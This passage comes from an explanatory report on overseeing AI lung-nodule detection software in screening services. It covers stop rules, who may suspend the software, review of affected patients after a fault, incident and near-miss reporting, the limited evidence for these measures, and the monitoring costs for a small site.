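The ACR tells practices to decide in advance who has the authority to take a product offline. The text it put to its Council includes examples of stop rules, but they all concern children, so a lung screening service has to write its own. The service might stop using the software at once if results appear under the wrong patient's name, if the software measures nodules in the wrong units, or if it fails to mark two obvious solid nodules of 8 mm or more in a month.

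The software should be easier to suspend than to restore. Any radiologist should be able to hide its output and read unaided, and a named lead radiologist should be able to suspend it for everyone without waiting for a meeting. The hospital's AI oversight group can then decide when to restore it. The ACR expects the group's members to be impartial, and a radiologist who asked for the product should not take part in decisions about it.

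After switching the software off, the service has to find the patients whose reports the fault may have affected. If the fault began with an update three months earlier, the service could have 1,250 scans to check, which would take about 57 hours to read unaided. A log of software releases and stored output can shorten the list. If the fault affects only nodules beside the chest wall on one scanner, for example, the service could begin with negative scans from that scanner.

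Radiologists need one simple way to report a suspected failure. The report should include the scan, the software release, the scanner settings, the output as displayed and the signed category. The five societies want each vendor to provide a named contact for unexpected errors. ACR also asks sites to judge whether a possible safety event needs a device report, which in the United States goes through the FDA's system. Britain's medicines and devices regulator has told manufacturers when to report software incidents. One of its examples is a failure to identify signs of acute stroke on a brain scan, and missing a plainly visible tumour on a lung scan seems comparable.

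A service should also report near misses, such as a 4B nodule that the software missed but the radiologist caught. Few hospitals report problems with medical devices, as *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes, so an absence of reports from other sites is not evidence that a product is safe.

### The evidence for these measures, and what they cost a small site

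Good evidence shows that software can perform differently after an update or at another hospital. Topalis and colleagues also cite the German HANSE trial, in which nodule volumes and Lung-RADS categories differed between products by enough to affect patients' care. But the societies and the ACR base their recommendations on expert agreement, and cite no trial showing that local testing or monitoring reduces missed cancers.

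Practical experience of monitoring is also limited. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe the monitoring of 17 algorithms that the Mayo Clinic developed, and note that few such accounts exist. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring as often manual, reactive and ad hoc. In a European survey that the five societies cite, a large majority of respondents did not regularly check their software's accuracy.

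The table estimates the cost for a site with 1,000 scans and about ten cancers a year.

| Measure | Support | Cost to the small site |
|---|---|---|
| Test on archived scans | Accuracy varies between sites | High if done alone, because 100 cancers would take ten years to collect |
| Silent running for three months | Practical advice | A delay and possibly a licence fee, for only 250 scans |
| Re-test after an update | A documented change in recall after a breast software update | Low once the test set exists |
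| Blinded re-reading of 100 scans a year | Practical advice | Between four and five hours of reading, plus time to settle disagreements |
| Counts of positives and overrides | Expert advice | Low if the report form records them automatically |
| Assess-AI membership | Expert advice, with no lung nodule use listed | $500 to register, plus fees from $1,500 |

The $1,500 Assess-AI fee is for an organisation with up to five radiologists and up to five locations. ACR does not state whether it is annual. Staff time is likely to cost more. Coombs and colleagues expect most of that time to be needed around the launch, scanner upgrades and new software releases.

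The five societies accept that a full local evaluation may not be feasible everywhere. At a minimum, they want a site to compare its scanners, protocols and patients with those in the vendor's tests. A small service could go further by sharing a test set with its neighbours, since ACR allows regional groups to do some of this work. It should also review its counts quarterly instead of monthly. With about 37 positive screens in a normal quarter, it would need about two quarters to notice an increase as large as the one in Seoul.
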